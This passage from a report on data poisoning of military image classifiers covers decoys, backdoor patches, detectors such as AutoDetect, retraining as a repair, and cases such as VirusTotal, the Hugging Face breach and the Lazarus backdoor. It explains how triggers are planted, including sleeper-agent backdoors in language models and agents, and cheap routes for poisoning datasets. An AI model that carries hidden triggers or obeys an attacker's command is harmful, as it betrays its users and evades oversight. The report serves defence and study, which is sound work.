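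A classifier trained on real images can also lose accuracy if those images show the wrong version of a vehicle. The near-perfect scores on MSTAR come from training and testing on the same individual vehicles, parked in the same places. Camus and colleagues trained a network on real images of one T-72 variant, and it identified 93 percent of new images of that variant but only 72 percent of images of the others. For the BMP-2, it identified 80 and 68 percent. Their classifier trained on simulated images did better on mixed variants, identifying 77 percent for the T-72 and 80 percent for the BMP-2.

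This experiment covers only two vehicle types, but it bears closely on deception. The classifier lost 13 to 22 points because its training images, though genuine and correctly labelled, showed only one variant. An army might cause a similar loss by hiding its newest variant and displaying the old one.

### How one mistake enters thousands of images

Camus and colleagues made a simulated training set in 2022 that covered three viewing heights and 720 compass angles, so each 3D model produced 2,160 images. Photographs of the real vehicles showed that several models were wrong. The ZIL-131 was 40 centimetres too long and lacked its front winch and rear bumper. The D7 bulldozer's blade was raised, while the real vehicle's blade had rested on the ground. The rear spoilers on the BTR-60 troop carrier were too high and caused reflections absent from the real images. A wooden log on an anti-aircraft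 vehicle had the radar properties of metal.

Each mistake recurs in every simulated image where the part in question would be visible. For the missing winch, this is the case p = 1 from the worked example, in which every example of a class is false in the same way. Generating more images cannot dilute the error, because the new images also lack the winch. More images did improve accuracy, which rose from 64 to 79 percent when Camus and colleagues went from 386 simulated images to 2,215 within a limited range of angles, because they gave the network more views of each vehicle.

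The size of a modelling error is a poor predictor of the damage it does. The model of the D7 bulldozer was the wrong size and its blade was in the wrong place, yet the classifier identified 82 percent of real D7s. It identified only 48 percent of BRDM-2 scout cars, for which Camus and colleagues listed no particular error. A bulldozer looks unlike the other nine vehicles, so a classifier can get much of its shape wrong and still recognise it. In the 2025 experiment, the classifier identified 99 percent of D7s but mistook a fifth of the T-72s for the very similar T-62. This fits the theoretical result that classes lying close together are the easiest to poison.

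Errors in simulating the surroundings can also lower a network's score. In the 2022 experiment, one version of the network scored 43 percent when the simulated ground was about as bright as the real ground, and 26 percent when it was much too dark. Varying the brightness at random gave 50 percent, better than the best fixed brightness.

Radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, so the shape of the ground changes how the vehicle looks in a radar image. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated the same 21,600 images under different assumptions about these bounces, trained classifiers on each set and tested them on MSTAR.

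| Assumption in every training image | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 78% |
| Perfectly flat ground | 79% |
| One rough surface (nine tried separately) | 82–86% |
| Rough surface chosen at random each time | 87% |

The convenient assumption of flat ground therefore lowered the result by about seven points compared with the best surface. The last row includes a small gain from averaging five networks. MSTAR's vehicles apparently all stood in the same field, so the loss from a wrong assumption about the surface could be larger in a war fought over varied ground.

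Random variation works when developers know which assumption is doubtful and choose a range that includes the true value. They would expect the ground to vary, but they would be much less likely to vary a launcher length taken from an apparently genuine manual. Combining two simulators, as Camus and colleagues did, would not expose a wrong length either, because both simulators used the same 3D models. It can correct only the differing errors the simulators make about how radar waves behave.

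They also suggest that real measurements are more useful for adjusting and checking a simulation than for training the network directly. This uses scarce images efficiently but gives each one more influence. A few radar images of a staged vehicle could determine the dimensions and materials used in all 2,160 simulated images. Camus and colleagues did not test false measurements of this kind, so the size of the effect is unknown.

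### Poisoned pictures of tanks and trucks

*AutoDetect*, by Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, reports one of the few poisoning experiments on images of military vehicles. The team collected 1,456 photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from public sources and called the dataset MilCivVeh. They tested a version of BadDet, a 2022 backdoor attack on object detectors. The attacker adds a small coloured patch to a share of the training images and relabels the objects in them as a chosen class, here "military truck". The trained detector should then label any object a military truck when the patch is in the image.

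The experiments covered two generations of YOLO, a widely used detector. The F1 score in the table measures performance on clean images and accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100. The ranges cover nine patch sizes.

| Detector | Poison rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86 |
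| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 95 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

The attack was weaker on MilCivVeh than on civilian photographs. BadDet had reported success rates of 49 and 76 percent on two standard datasets at a 30 percent poison rate. On MilCivVeh, the attack needed a 40 percent poison rate to approach 49 percent success, and at that rate the detector performed so badly on ordinary images that its developers would almost certainly notice.

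Even those success rates probably overstate how well the backdoor worked. Liezenga and colleagues found that the poisoned detectors often mistook objects for trucks in images without a patch, at a rate similar to or higher than in images with one. They conclude that the false labels seem to have caused most of the errors and the patch few of them. The attack was therefore closer to crude mislabelling than to a hidden trigger. Patch size also made no consistent difference.

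At a 30 percent poison rate, the F1 score dropped by 8 to 17 points. A loss that size would matter in combat and might satisfy an attacker who only wanted to worsen target recognition. But an intruder would succeed only if the developers missed false labels on nearly a third of their images and never tested the model on correctly labelled ones, which is unlikely. A staged deception is more likely to reach such a rate within a rare class and to contaminate the test set as well.

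In an earlier military experiment with much simpler data, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, Strom (2021) poisoned classifiers that separate two clusters of simulated points. On average, the classifiers kept 77.5 percent of their previous accuracy. Moving the clusters further apart did not visibly reduce the damage, which seems to conflict with the finding by Suya and colleagues that well-separated classes are harder to poison. The results probably differ because Strom made each attack as strong as it had to be, whereas Suya and colleagues limited how extreme a false example could be. Strom's result is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a forecast for a fielded system.

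A painted symbol that could serve as a backdoor trigger in photographs may hardly alter a radar echo, which depends on an object's shape and materials. The misplaced spoilers on the simulated BTR-60 show that a small change of shape can alter a radar image, but a useful trigger would also have to remain recognisable from different viewing angles. Pasting a bright spot into a finished radar image does not show that any real object could produce that spot.

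MSTAR is also an awkward dataset for testing radar backdoors. Because each vehicle stands in the same place in the training and test images, Camus and colleagues warn that a network may learn to recognise the surroundings, such as nearby bushes, instead of the vehicle. An experimenter would have to separate the effect of a planted trigger from the effects of these background cues.

### Why reported success rates differ so widely

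Early papers on poisoning often described nearly unbeatable attacks. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-created four of these attacks under conditions close to the original ones and got success rates between 69 and 92 percent. They then changed the conditions one at a time.

Much of the attacks' success depended on experimental details that few developers would reproduce. One attack, feature collision, alters training images so that the network represents them almost exactly as it represents the target image. Its success rate fell from 92 to 51 percent when the victim used a more common training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as most developers do. The success rate of a related attack, convex polytope, fell from 88 to 19 percent. Mirroring the target image cut feature collision's success rate to 7 percent.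 This is a serious problem for anyone trying to hide a vehicle, because a sensor never records a vehicle in exactly the same way twice.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks on a common benchmark. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cars and dogs. They allowed 500 poisoned images among 50,000 and limited how visibly the attacker could alter each one. Against networks trained from scratch, five of the attacks succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, while the sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26 percent of the time.

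When developers started from a pretrained model, an attack named Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85 percent of trials if the attacker had the same pretrained network, and in 8.5 percent if the attacker had to guess the network. Military developers who build on a public model may therefore give up much of the protection that secrecy would provide, because an opponent can download the same model and prepare the poison on it.

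The benchmark is now five years old, and its averages don't show how much success varies between attempts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran the method behind Witches' Brew against 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the other classes. With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, the average success rate was 79 percent. More than half of the attempts worked in all eight repetitions, but about a sixth worked less than 40 percent of the time. The average is much higher than the benchmark's 26 percent partly because Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the victim's network and training procedure.

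The researchers could predict which pictures would resist poisoning. They trained networks on clean data 100 times and recorded how often each test picture was classified correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on pictures of planes that the networks almost always classified correctly, compared with 94 percent for those they classified correctly least often. The network's confidence at the end of training did not reliably predict whether an attack would succeed. In one comparison, confidence was above 99 percent for both groups of pictures, yet the attack succeeded on 47 percent of one group and 91 percent of the other.

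The difference can be easier to see at low poison rates. For pictures of dogs, 500 poisoned images were enough to fool the network on almost any target. With 50, the attack succeeded on 26 percent of the hard targets and 66 percent of the easy ones. This suggests that poisoning would be more likely to make a launcher classifier miss a half-hidden vehicle at an unusual angle than one parked in the open. It also makes a single attack success rate a poor guide to whether poisoning would work for the particular vehicle an opponent wants to protect.

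In a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues backdoored language models with 250 documents. That figure should not be taken as the number of pictures needed to poison an image classifier. A trigger phrase in text is always the same string of characters, while a trigger in a photograph changes with distance, light and angle. The language models also learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, which is a simpler task than overriding everything in a picture that indicates a tank.

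The number of poisoned images needed for an attack differs between experiments. On MilCivVeh, BadDet succeeded at most 10 percent of the time with a 20 percent poison rate, which amounts to fewer than 300 images. Yet Xu and colleagues often changed the classification of one chosen picture with only 50 poisoned images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison rate at 1 percent and varied the size of the dataset, success rates did not consistently rise or fall. The danger to image classifiers in general therefore cannot be described by a fixed number or percentage of poisoned images.

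### How well detectors find the poison

Liezenga and colleagues designed AutoDetect to find patches like BadDet's before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patches badly. AutoDetect divides each image into small squares, finds the one with the largest rebuilding error and flags the image if that error is unusually high compared with a set of clean images.

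The detectors were compared by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AutoDetect scored 0.94 on MilCivVeh and about 0.97 on two civilian datasets. PAD, an existing method for locating patches, scored 0.90 on MilCivVeh but only 0.63 on the largest dataset. Three methods that factories use to spot defective products did no better than chance on the largest dataset, probably because factory images look much more alike than photographs of the world do.

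AutoDetect's main weakness is small patches. In its standard setting, it looks for patches 25 pixels wide in an image 320 pixels wide. On the largest dataset, its score fell to 0.53 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.50 for patches 10 pixels wide. Setting it to look for smaller patches raised those scores to 0.83 and 0.63. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small could do much harm. In their own attacks on YOLOv10, however, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate at a 30 percent poison rate, although mislabelling may explain much of that figure too.

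Half of the images in this test were poisoned, so a detector that scored well would still raise many false alarms in practice if few images were poisoned. On one civilian dataset, AutoDetect sorted 95 percent of images correctly. Suppose it made the same share of mistakes on clean and poisoned images, and a force used it to screen 10,000 images, of which 100 were poisoned. It would catch 95 of those but also flag 495 clean images, so only about one in six flagged images would be poisoned. The force would still have far fewer images to check by hand, 590 instead of 10,000.

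AutoDetect needs some clean images for comparison, but 99 were enough for MilCivVeh, and analysts could check that many by hand. Liezenga and colleagues have not yet measured whether removing the flagged images would produce a sound detector. The method would be unlikely to detect staged scenes, because the autoencoder would reconstruct a picture of a convincing decoy as accurately as any other image.

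Xu and colleagues propose ranking inputs by how easy they would be to attack and giving the most vulnerable ones extra protection, such as a manual check or a second model's opinion, rather than searching for poisoned training images. This could help against subtle changes that patch detectors would miss. But calculating the ranking requires clean data, which a force that suspects its dataset may not have.

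The ranking also failed on a dataset with only 500 training images per class. In one test, the attack worked on 66 percent of the images ranked hardest and 25 percent of those ranked easiest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that had not learned the classes well enough to give a stable signal. Image collections of rare enemy equipment are often even smaller.

### What laboratory designs assume

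In most of these experiments, the attacker has knowledge that a real enemy would struggle to obtain. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the attacker knows the clean training set, the type of network, the training procedure and the exact picture to be misclassified. This is a sensible way to measure the greatest possible danger, and a well-placed insider might know nearly as much. An army that arranges vehicles for a passing satellite knows almost none of these things. Strom found that, even with simple clusters of points, an attacker who knew only the general pattern of the data did considerably worse than one who had the data itself. Liezenga and colleagues likewise note that BadDet's results varied so erratically that an attacker would need repeated trials on the victim's detector to find good settings.

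Researchers who build benchmarks also usually limit the attacker to image changes that a person would hardly notice. Armies have no reason to observe such a limit, since they can build a false launcher or cover a tank in foliage. Strom remarks that military deception usually involves large and visible changes. Staged scenes could therefore mislead a classifier more often than the low success rates in the 2021 benchmark suggest. Tests with the wrong vehicle variant or a faulty 3D model are a closer comparison, although nobody chose those errors to cause the most harm.

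These experiments included little physical testing of triggers. Liezenga and colleagues added every patch to the image file after the photograph was taken, and in the attack tests they always put it in the top left corner. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether patches fixed to real vehicles would work as well or be as easy to detect. Mud, shadow or a change of angle might weaken a physical patch, and a patch on a vehicle would appear much smaller from the air than from the ground.

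The sensors and scenes are similarly narrow. Most MilCivVeh photographs were taken from the ground and show vehicles large in the frame, whereas vehicles seen from a drone or satellite appear small and from above. The MSTAR tests use one airborne radar, ten types of vehicle and downward viewing angles that differ by only a few degrees between training and testing. Neither dataset shows the same vehicle through several sensors at once, so neither can be used to test whether a classifier that combines radar, infrared and ordinary photographs would resist a decoy built to fool only one of them.

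## Experiments on whether retraining removes the damage

The poisoning experiments described so far ended with the first round of training, but a fielded classifier can go on learning from new wartime images. Retraining on enough correct images to outweigh the false ones restores ordinary accuracy fairly well, but is much less effective at removing backdoors. It can fail altogether if the opponent also influences the new images.

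Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers keep training an existing model on new examples instead of training a new one from scratch. The tests mainly use CIFAR-10 and other small public datasets, and none uses military images.

### How far ordinary accuracy recovers

Some kinds of bad early data do lasting harm, while others do almost none. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on blurred photographs, then switched to sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. Networks trained on blur for more than the first 40 to 60 passes never caught up, and the worst made about three times as many errors as a network trained only on sharp images. But when the researchers permuted the class labels or turned the pictures upside down, the network soon recovered after the correction. Even replacing the pictures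 with random noise did less damage than blur. Achille and colleagues argue that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that there is no fine detail to look for.

If military classifiers behave the same way, wrong labels on real launchers would be easier to correct than images that lack important details. An intruder who relabels launchers as fuel trucks leaves the images intact, so the network still learns what launchers look like. A dataset of plywood decoys or crude simulations may not show the details of a real launcher.

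The damage from blur arises partly because developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. This rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a rate that fell by 3 percent after every pass, so that after 100 passes it was below a twentieth of its starting value. Resetting the rate when the clean images arrived removed almost all of the damage. Starting with only 1,000 photographs, 2 percent of the dataset, did more damage than starting with corrupted images, but resetting the rate removed that damage completely.

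The reset worked less well when Pawlak corrupted only some of the classes. The network kept confusing those classes with similar-looking ones while its overall accuracy stayed high. Staged deception would probably resemble this case, since it would corrupt the launcher images but not the truck and ship images.

### When the force knows which examples are false

The most reliable repair is to delete the false examples and train a new model. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tests this on CIFAR-10 with up to half of the labels flipped. A small network scored 90.2 percent after training on the complete, correct dataset. When trained with the mislabelled images removed, it scored between 86.9 and 89.8 percent, depending on how many were removed.

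Retraining a large model can take too long, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to cancel the influence of chosen examples. *MUBox* (2025) reports that most of the methods it tested neutralised a backdoor planted with 5,000 images and kept accuracy high, though five did not. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues gave eight methods a complete list of the poisoned examples, and none dealt with every kind of poisoning. The results probably differ partly because Pawelczyk and colleagues included subtle alterations to correctly labelled images, while *MUBox* covers flipped labels and backdoors.

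A military force would rarely have a complete list of the poisoned samples. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that even training from scratch fails if unidentified poisoned samples remain in the dataset, because the new model learns the trigger again. After an intrusion, edit histories might narrow the search, but they would not help identify staged scenes.

A newer approach is meant to keep the network from learning the backdoor, without needing a list of poisoned examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch that learns the backdoor before the main part of the network can. This cut attack success to nearly zero in most tests, even at a 50 percent poison rate. At a 1 percent rate, it somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs against two of the attacks, because the branch did not reliably distinguish a weak backdoor from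 other easily learned patterns.

### Backdoors after clean fine-tuning

Clean images provide little training signal for removing a backdoor. They do not contain the trigger, so a model can classify every one of them correctly without changing how it responds to the trigger.

Backdoors can nevertheless fade. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10 percent of a network's initial training data, which made the trigger work at least 99 percent of the time. They then updated the network 15 times with correctly labelled images that shifted a little further each time, in colour for photographs and in angle for handwritten digits. The updates kept accuracy on the photographs at about 92 percent, when it would otherwise have dropped to 74 percent, and the backdoor gradually stopped working. Larger shifts in the images erased it sooner, so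 backdoors may fade faster when a force retrains on wartime images that look very different from its peacetime ones.

Backdoors planted in the initial model usually outlasted those planted in a later update, and conspicuous triggers outlasted faint ones. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary physical objects might serve as lasting triggers that don't arouse suspicion. They also found that a partly faded backdoor is hard to detect. Two standard detectors rely on a trigger working nearly every time, and when the researchers relaxed that requirement, the detectors began to flag clean networks.

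Beyond a certain poison rate, the backdoors in these tests disappeared sooner. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most backdoors at poison rates of 10 percent and above, but did badly at low rates. The table gives averages for four attacks at poison rates of 1 and 0.5 percent.

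| Repair with clean images | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 90% |
| Retrain the last layer only | 94.4% | 91% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 92.6% | 74% |
| Reset the last layer, then fine-tune everything | 93.6% | 53% |
| Reset the last layer, then retrain only the others | 91.8% | 15% |

Min and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents images internally. At a 10 percent poison rate, images with the trigger form their own group, so retraining can reclassify them without disturbing much else. At 1 percent, they are mixed in with genuine members of the class the attacker chose. Poisoning at a low rate, which is the hardest to notice in a dataset, is therefore also hard to remove by fine-tuning.

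Their own method resets the model's last layer and applies a penalty if the layer moves back toward its old values during retraining. Retraining took ten passes through 1,000 clean images, 2 percent of the training set. Across 19 combinations of attack and poison rate, the average attack success rate fell from 88 to 0.5 percent, while accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 93.1 percent. The method performed well even with 50 clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set, accuracy fell further, from 85.2 to 79.7 percent.

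Those researchers could measure how much of each backdoor remained because they had planted it. A military force that does not know the trigger can only measure its model's accuracy on ordinary data. In one of the tests by Min and colleagues, a fine-tuned network classified 92 percent of clean images correctly but still gave the attacker's chosen output more than 99 percent of the time when the trigger was present.

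Results for the same repair can also vary greatly between set-ups. In *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), fine-tuning removed a simple patch backdoor from all 11 networks in one set-up but from only 1 of 8 in another, which used a different network and a lower poison rate. *TARE* also tested repairs on networks with essentially no poison. Fine-pruning, which disables some neurons before fine-tuning, lowered such a network's accuracy by 3.8 points when 1 percent of the clean data was available, and by 0.3 points when all of it was. A force with few verified images could therefore damage a sound model by repairing it on a false suspicion of poisoning.

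Evidence from outside image recognition is also mixed. In *BAFFLE* (2022), backdoors in poisoned reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by pursuing rewards, still worked after fine-tuning for a tenth as long as the original training. *Active Poisoning* (2024) poisoned 5 percent of the training data for classifiers of brain signals, then fine-tuned each entire classifier with labels for 20 percent of a new user's data. On one dataset, the triggers then worked at most 22 percent of the time.

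Some targeted attacks that do not use a trigger survive retraining less well. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that feature collision, for example, fails once the developer retrains the network's inner layers. Developers who update only the last layer to save time do not get that protection.

### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

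Clarke and colleagues made a backdoor in a digit classifier stronger by adding clean images, and they found the same effect in language models. They told Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. In Gemma-3-4b-it, a model about half the size, the rate rose from 0 to 98.7 percent.

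Neither training for longer on the poisoned lists alone nor adding general instructions instead of number lists had this effect. In the digit experiment, extra images of digits that the attacker had never poisoned slightly weakened the backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues turn their explanation into a simple regression model, in which a network can attribute an odd response to the task, such as continuing a list, or to the trigger. The share of the response that the trigger ends up producing is

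L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely they resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3 percent without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 percent. Adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3 percent, however many there are.

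The experiments used two small language models and one very small image classifier, with poison that the researchers built themselves. Nearly all of the language-model tests adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and the effect has not been tested in larger models with full fine-tuning. The clean and poisoned examples were also together in one training set, so the finding applies most directly to a force that retrains on its whole archive of peacetime and wartime images. Updating an already poisoned model with new images alone is closer to the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which backdoors faded.

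Other studies disagree about whether clean data dilutes poison. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in an AI safety classifier, whatever the size of the training set. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found that the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, and that 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A force could not use these results to work out how many clean images would make an old backdoor harmless.

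### Poisoning the updates

An opponent who can poison the data used for retraining can add a backdoor even if the original training data was clean. When Li and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the images in a single update, the trigger usually worked more than 98 percent of the time immediately afterwards. Later clean updates weakened the backdoor, but it lasted longer if the attacker kept poisoning updates.

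A repaired model may be easier to poison a second time. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that, with 1 percent of the training data poisoned, implanting a backdoor took 15 passes through the data in a clean network but only three to six in a repaired one. Networks repaired with the paper's own method were less vulnerable than those repaired with some others. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the trigger worked only 2 percent of the time after three passes, compared with 76 percent in a network repaired with another method.

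In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) report the sharpest loss of ordinary accuracy. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes. In a conventional attack, one poisoned batch of 100 images then lowered its accuracy from 83 to 72 percent. In their own attack, they slightly altered every image during two further passes, while accuracy stayed near 82 percent. The altered images made up about 4.8 percent of all the training input. The alterations made the network so sensitive to one particular batch of clean images that a single update on it cut accuracy to 28 percent.

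For this attack, the attacker has to calculate each alteration from the model's current parameters, which in practice would take an intruder inside the update system. The damage would also be obvious, and the force could return to a copy of the model saved before the attack, if it had kept one.

Some models adapt during use without any labels, by treating their own answers as correct and retraining on them. In the earlier example with bell curves for trucks and launchers, this can help or harm, depending on how common launchers are. If a model starts at the poisoned threshold of 2.5 and receives equal numbers of trucks and real launchers, repeated retraining moves the threshold back to 1 and raises detection from 31 to 84 percent. But if only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the threshold drifts almost to the truck average, and the model flags nearly half of all trucks as launchers.

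Decoys do more harm to a model that labels its own data than to one trained on analysts' labels. In the case with equal numbers of trucks and launchers, suppose decoys with an average signature of 5 make up a tenth of everything the model receives. Its threshold settles at about 1.71, where it detects 61 percent of launchers. If analysts labelled the same data and mistook every decoy for a launcher, detection would be 77 percent, because they would still label the faint launchers correctly. The self-labelling model labels those launchers as trucks, which raises its threshold further.

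### Updating fast or cautiously

Retraining at a higher learning rate removes a backdoor sooner but can make the model less accurate. When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate for updates from 0.005 to 0.5, every backdoor's success rate fell to 50 percent or lower after one clean update. But after 15 updates, accuracy on the photographs was 60 percent instead of 92. A schedule that raised and then lowered the rate within each update usually disabled the backdoor in one update and kept accuracy at 91 percent.

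Those updates contained only correct labels. If some of the new examples are false, a high learning rate gives them more influence too. The force then has to decide whether to use new examples immediately or check them first. The recovery formula for the launcher example allows a rough comparison of the two options. Suppose all 1,000 peacetime launcher examples are false. Analysts label 50 new "launchers" a day, a fifth of which are decoys, and each new example counts as much as ten old ones. A thorough check takes five days and removes every decoy.

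| Day of the war | Launchers detected if the force updates at once | Launchers detected if it checks first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 31% |
| 10 | 69% | 69% |
| 20 | 72% | 78% |
| 40 | 74% | 82% |

Updating at once works much better in the first week, when the peacetime data does the most harm, but checking the new examples first works better after day 10. If fewer of the new examples were decoys, updating at once would remain the better choice for longer. If the peacetime data had been sound, there would be little reason to hurry.

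The force could also use new examples at once, then delete any that later fail the check and retrain without them. Doing so requires a record of where each example came from and which versions of the model used it. Testing every update on a fixed set of verified images before release would stop a sudden collapse like the one Pang and colleagues produced, but would cause some delay.

### Why wartime labels are a harder case

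In the fine-tuning experiments, Li and colleagues could update a network as soon as conditions changed because their images came from a public dataset that was already labelled. In a war, there may be no proof that a vehicle was a launcher until it fires or troops reach the site. By then its owner may have repainted the other launchers, so the correctly labelled image would no longer show what they look like. The experiments do not measure how much such a delay would reduce accuracy.

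Labels may also be scarcer than the experiments suggest. Min and colleagues used 1,000 clean images, about 100 for each of ten classes, and their smallest set had about five per class. Their networks had already learned from thousands of genuine images of every class. A military might be able to verify five pictures of a launcher, but a network trained only on decoys would have to learn what a launcher looks like from those five.

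The labels may be wrong. A burnt-out decoy can look much like a burnt-out launcher from the air, and the crew that fired on it has reason to believe it was real. If an analyst accepts the crew's report, the decoy enters the training set as a confirmed launcher and receives the extra weight the force gives to wartime examples.

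## Reported tampering with training data and the access it needed

There is no confirmed public case of an opponent poisoning a military training set. The nearest documented cases come from civilian software, and several are demonstrations by researchers.

Officials have warned of data poisoning but have not reported an incident. According to Breaking Defense (2024), Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's software chief, was less worried about chatbots than about the "regular" AI that soldiers will use to make decisions in battle. *SABER*, which describes a test programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, notes that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. The analyst Mark Ginsberg writes in Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoning in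 its own systems.

Some supposed real-world examples of poisoning are evasion attacks, which fool a model without altering its training data. A U.S. Naval Institute article calls poisoning "not theoretical" but cites two such attacks, in which an image classifier mistook turtles for rifles and a Chinese firm tricked a Tesla into driving towards oncoming traffic. Surveys are also weak evidence. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) cites one in which 26 percent of American and British organisations reported facing data poisoning, but an organisation can report an attack without knowing whether any model learned from the poisoned data.

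### Tampering with civilian models and datasets

The incident most like a military deception is the 2020 poisoning of VirusTotal, recorded in PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. VirusTotal collects suspicious files from anyone who uploads them and shares them with security companies. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware and traced it to altered copies of a single program. Some of the copies did not run, but scanners still assigned them to the family, so the files were in effect decoys. The uploader did not need to break into a security company's dataset, because the companies collected the files themselves.

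Microsoft's Tay chatbot is an early case of poisoning through live updating. Hershkovitz recounts that in 2016 users rapidly changed its behaviour by talking to it. They needed only the ability to send it messages, and anyone who read its replies could see the results.

An attacker can reach many more victims through a public repository. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for developers to download, confirmed a cyberattack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before*). The attacker got in through a malicious dataset that made the company's processing software run the attacker's code (techscoop, *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach*). The attacker reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models or datasets, so this is not a known case of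 poisoning, but it shows that an outsider could get part of the way to the files that other developers train on.

In November 2026, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, can make AI coding agents run an attacker's code. The same week, Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor in a finished model without tampering with its training data or retraining it. The model then carries out the attacker's command when a trigger appears, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the technique requires changes to fewer than ten neurons.

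Lazarus leaves every training example genuine, so it is not strictly data poisoning. The result could be much the same for a military developer who builds on a downloaded model, except that inspecting the dataset would reveal nothing wrong. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the abnormal edits by examining the model's parameters. Observing a model's behavior is a much weaker check because, as Microsoft points out in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a backdoored language model behaves normally under almost all conditions. The Lazarus demonstration concerned AI agents, and a backdoor in an image classifier would also have to survive the military's own fine-tuning.

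### How cheaply someone can alter a web-scale dataset

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other government agencies, describes two inexpensive ways to alter very large public datasets. Both rely on the delay between one person checking the data and another downloading it.

The first, split-view poisoning, works on image collections that are lists of web addresses. Each developer downloads the pictures from the original sites, but some of those sites' domain names have lapsed. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain controls what later developers download from it, even though the list has not changed. Researchers found enough domains for sale to attack ten popular datasets this way. Enough domains to poison a dataset often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of captioned images. PromptRiskDB lists the work as an exercise, not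 an incident.

Frontrunning poisoning exploits the schedule on which a website's contents are copied. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its contents twice a month, and many developers train models on it. An attacker who makes a false edit just before the copying starts can get it into the published copy before a volunteer editor removes it from the live page. The NSA and its partners cite an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way.

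These figures measure how much data an attacker could control, not how far a model trained on that data would go wrong. An air force is also unlikely to get its satellite images of launchers from a public list of web addresses. Data poisoned this way would mostly reach the pretrained models that military developers start from, and the attacker cannot know which force will use a model or how much it will be fine-tuned.

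### The Pravda network

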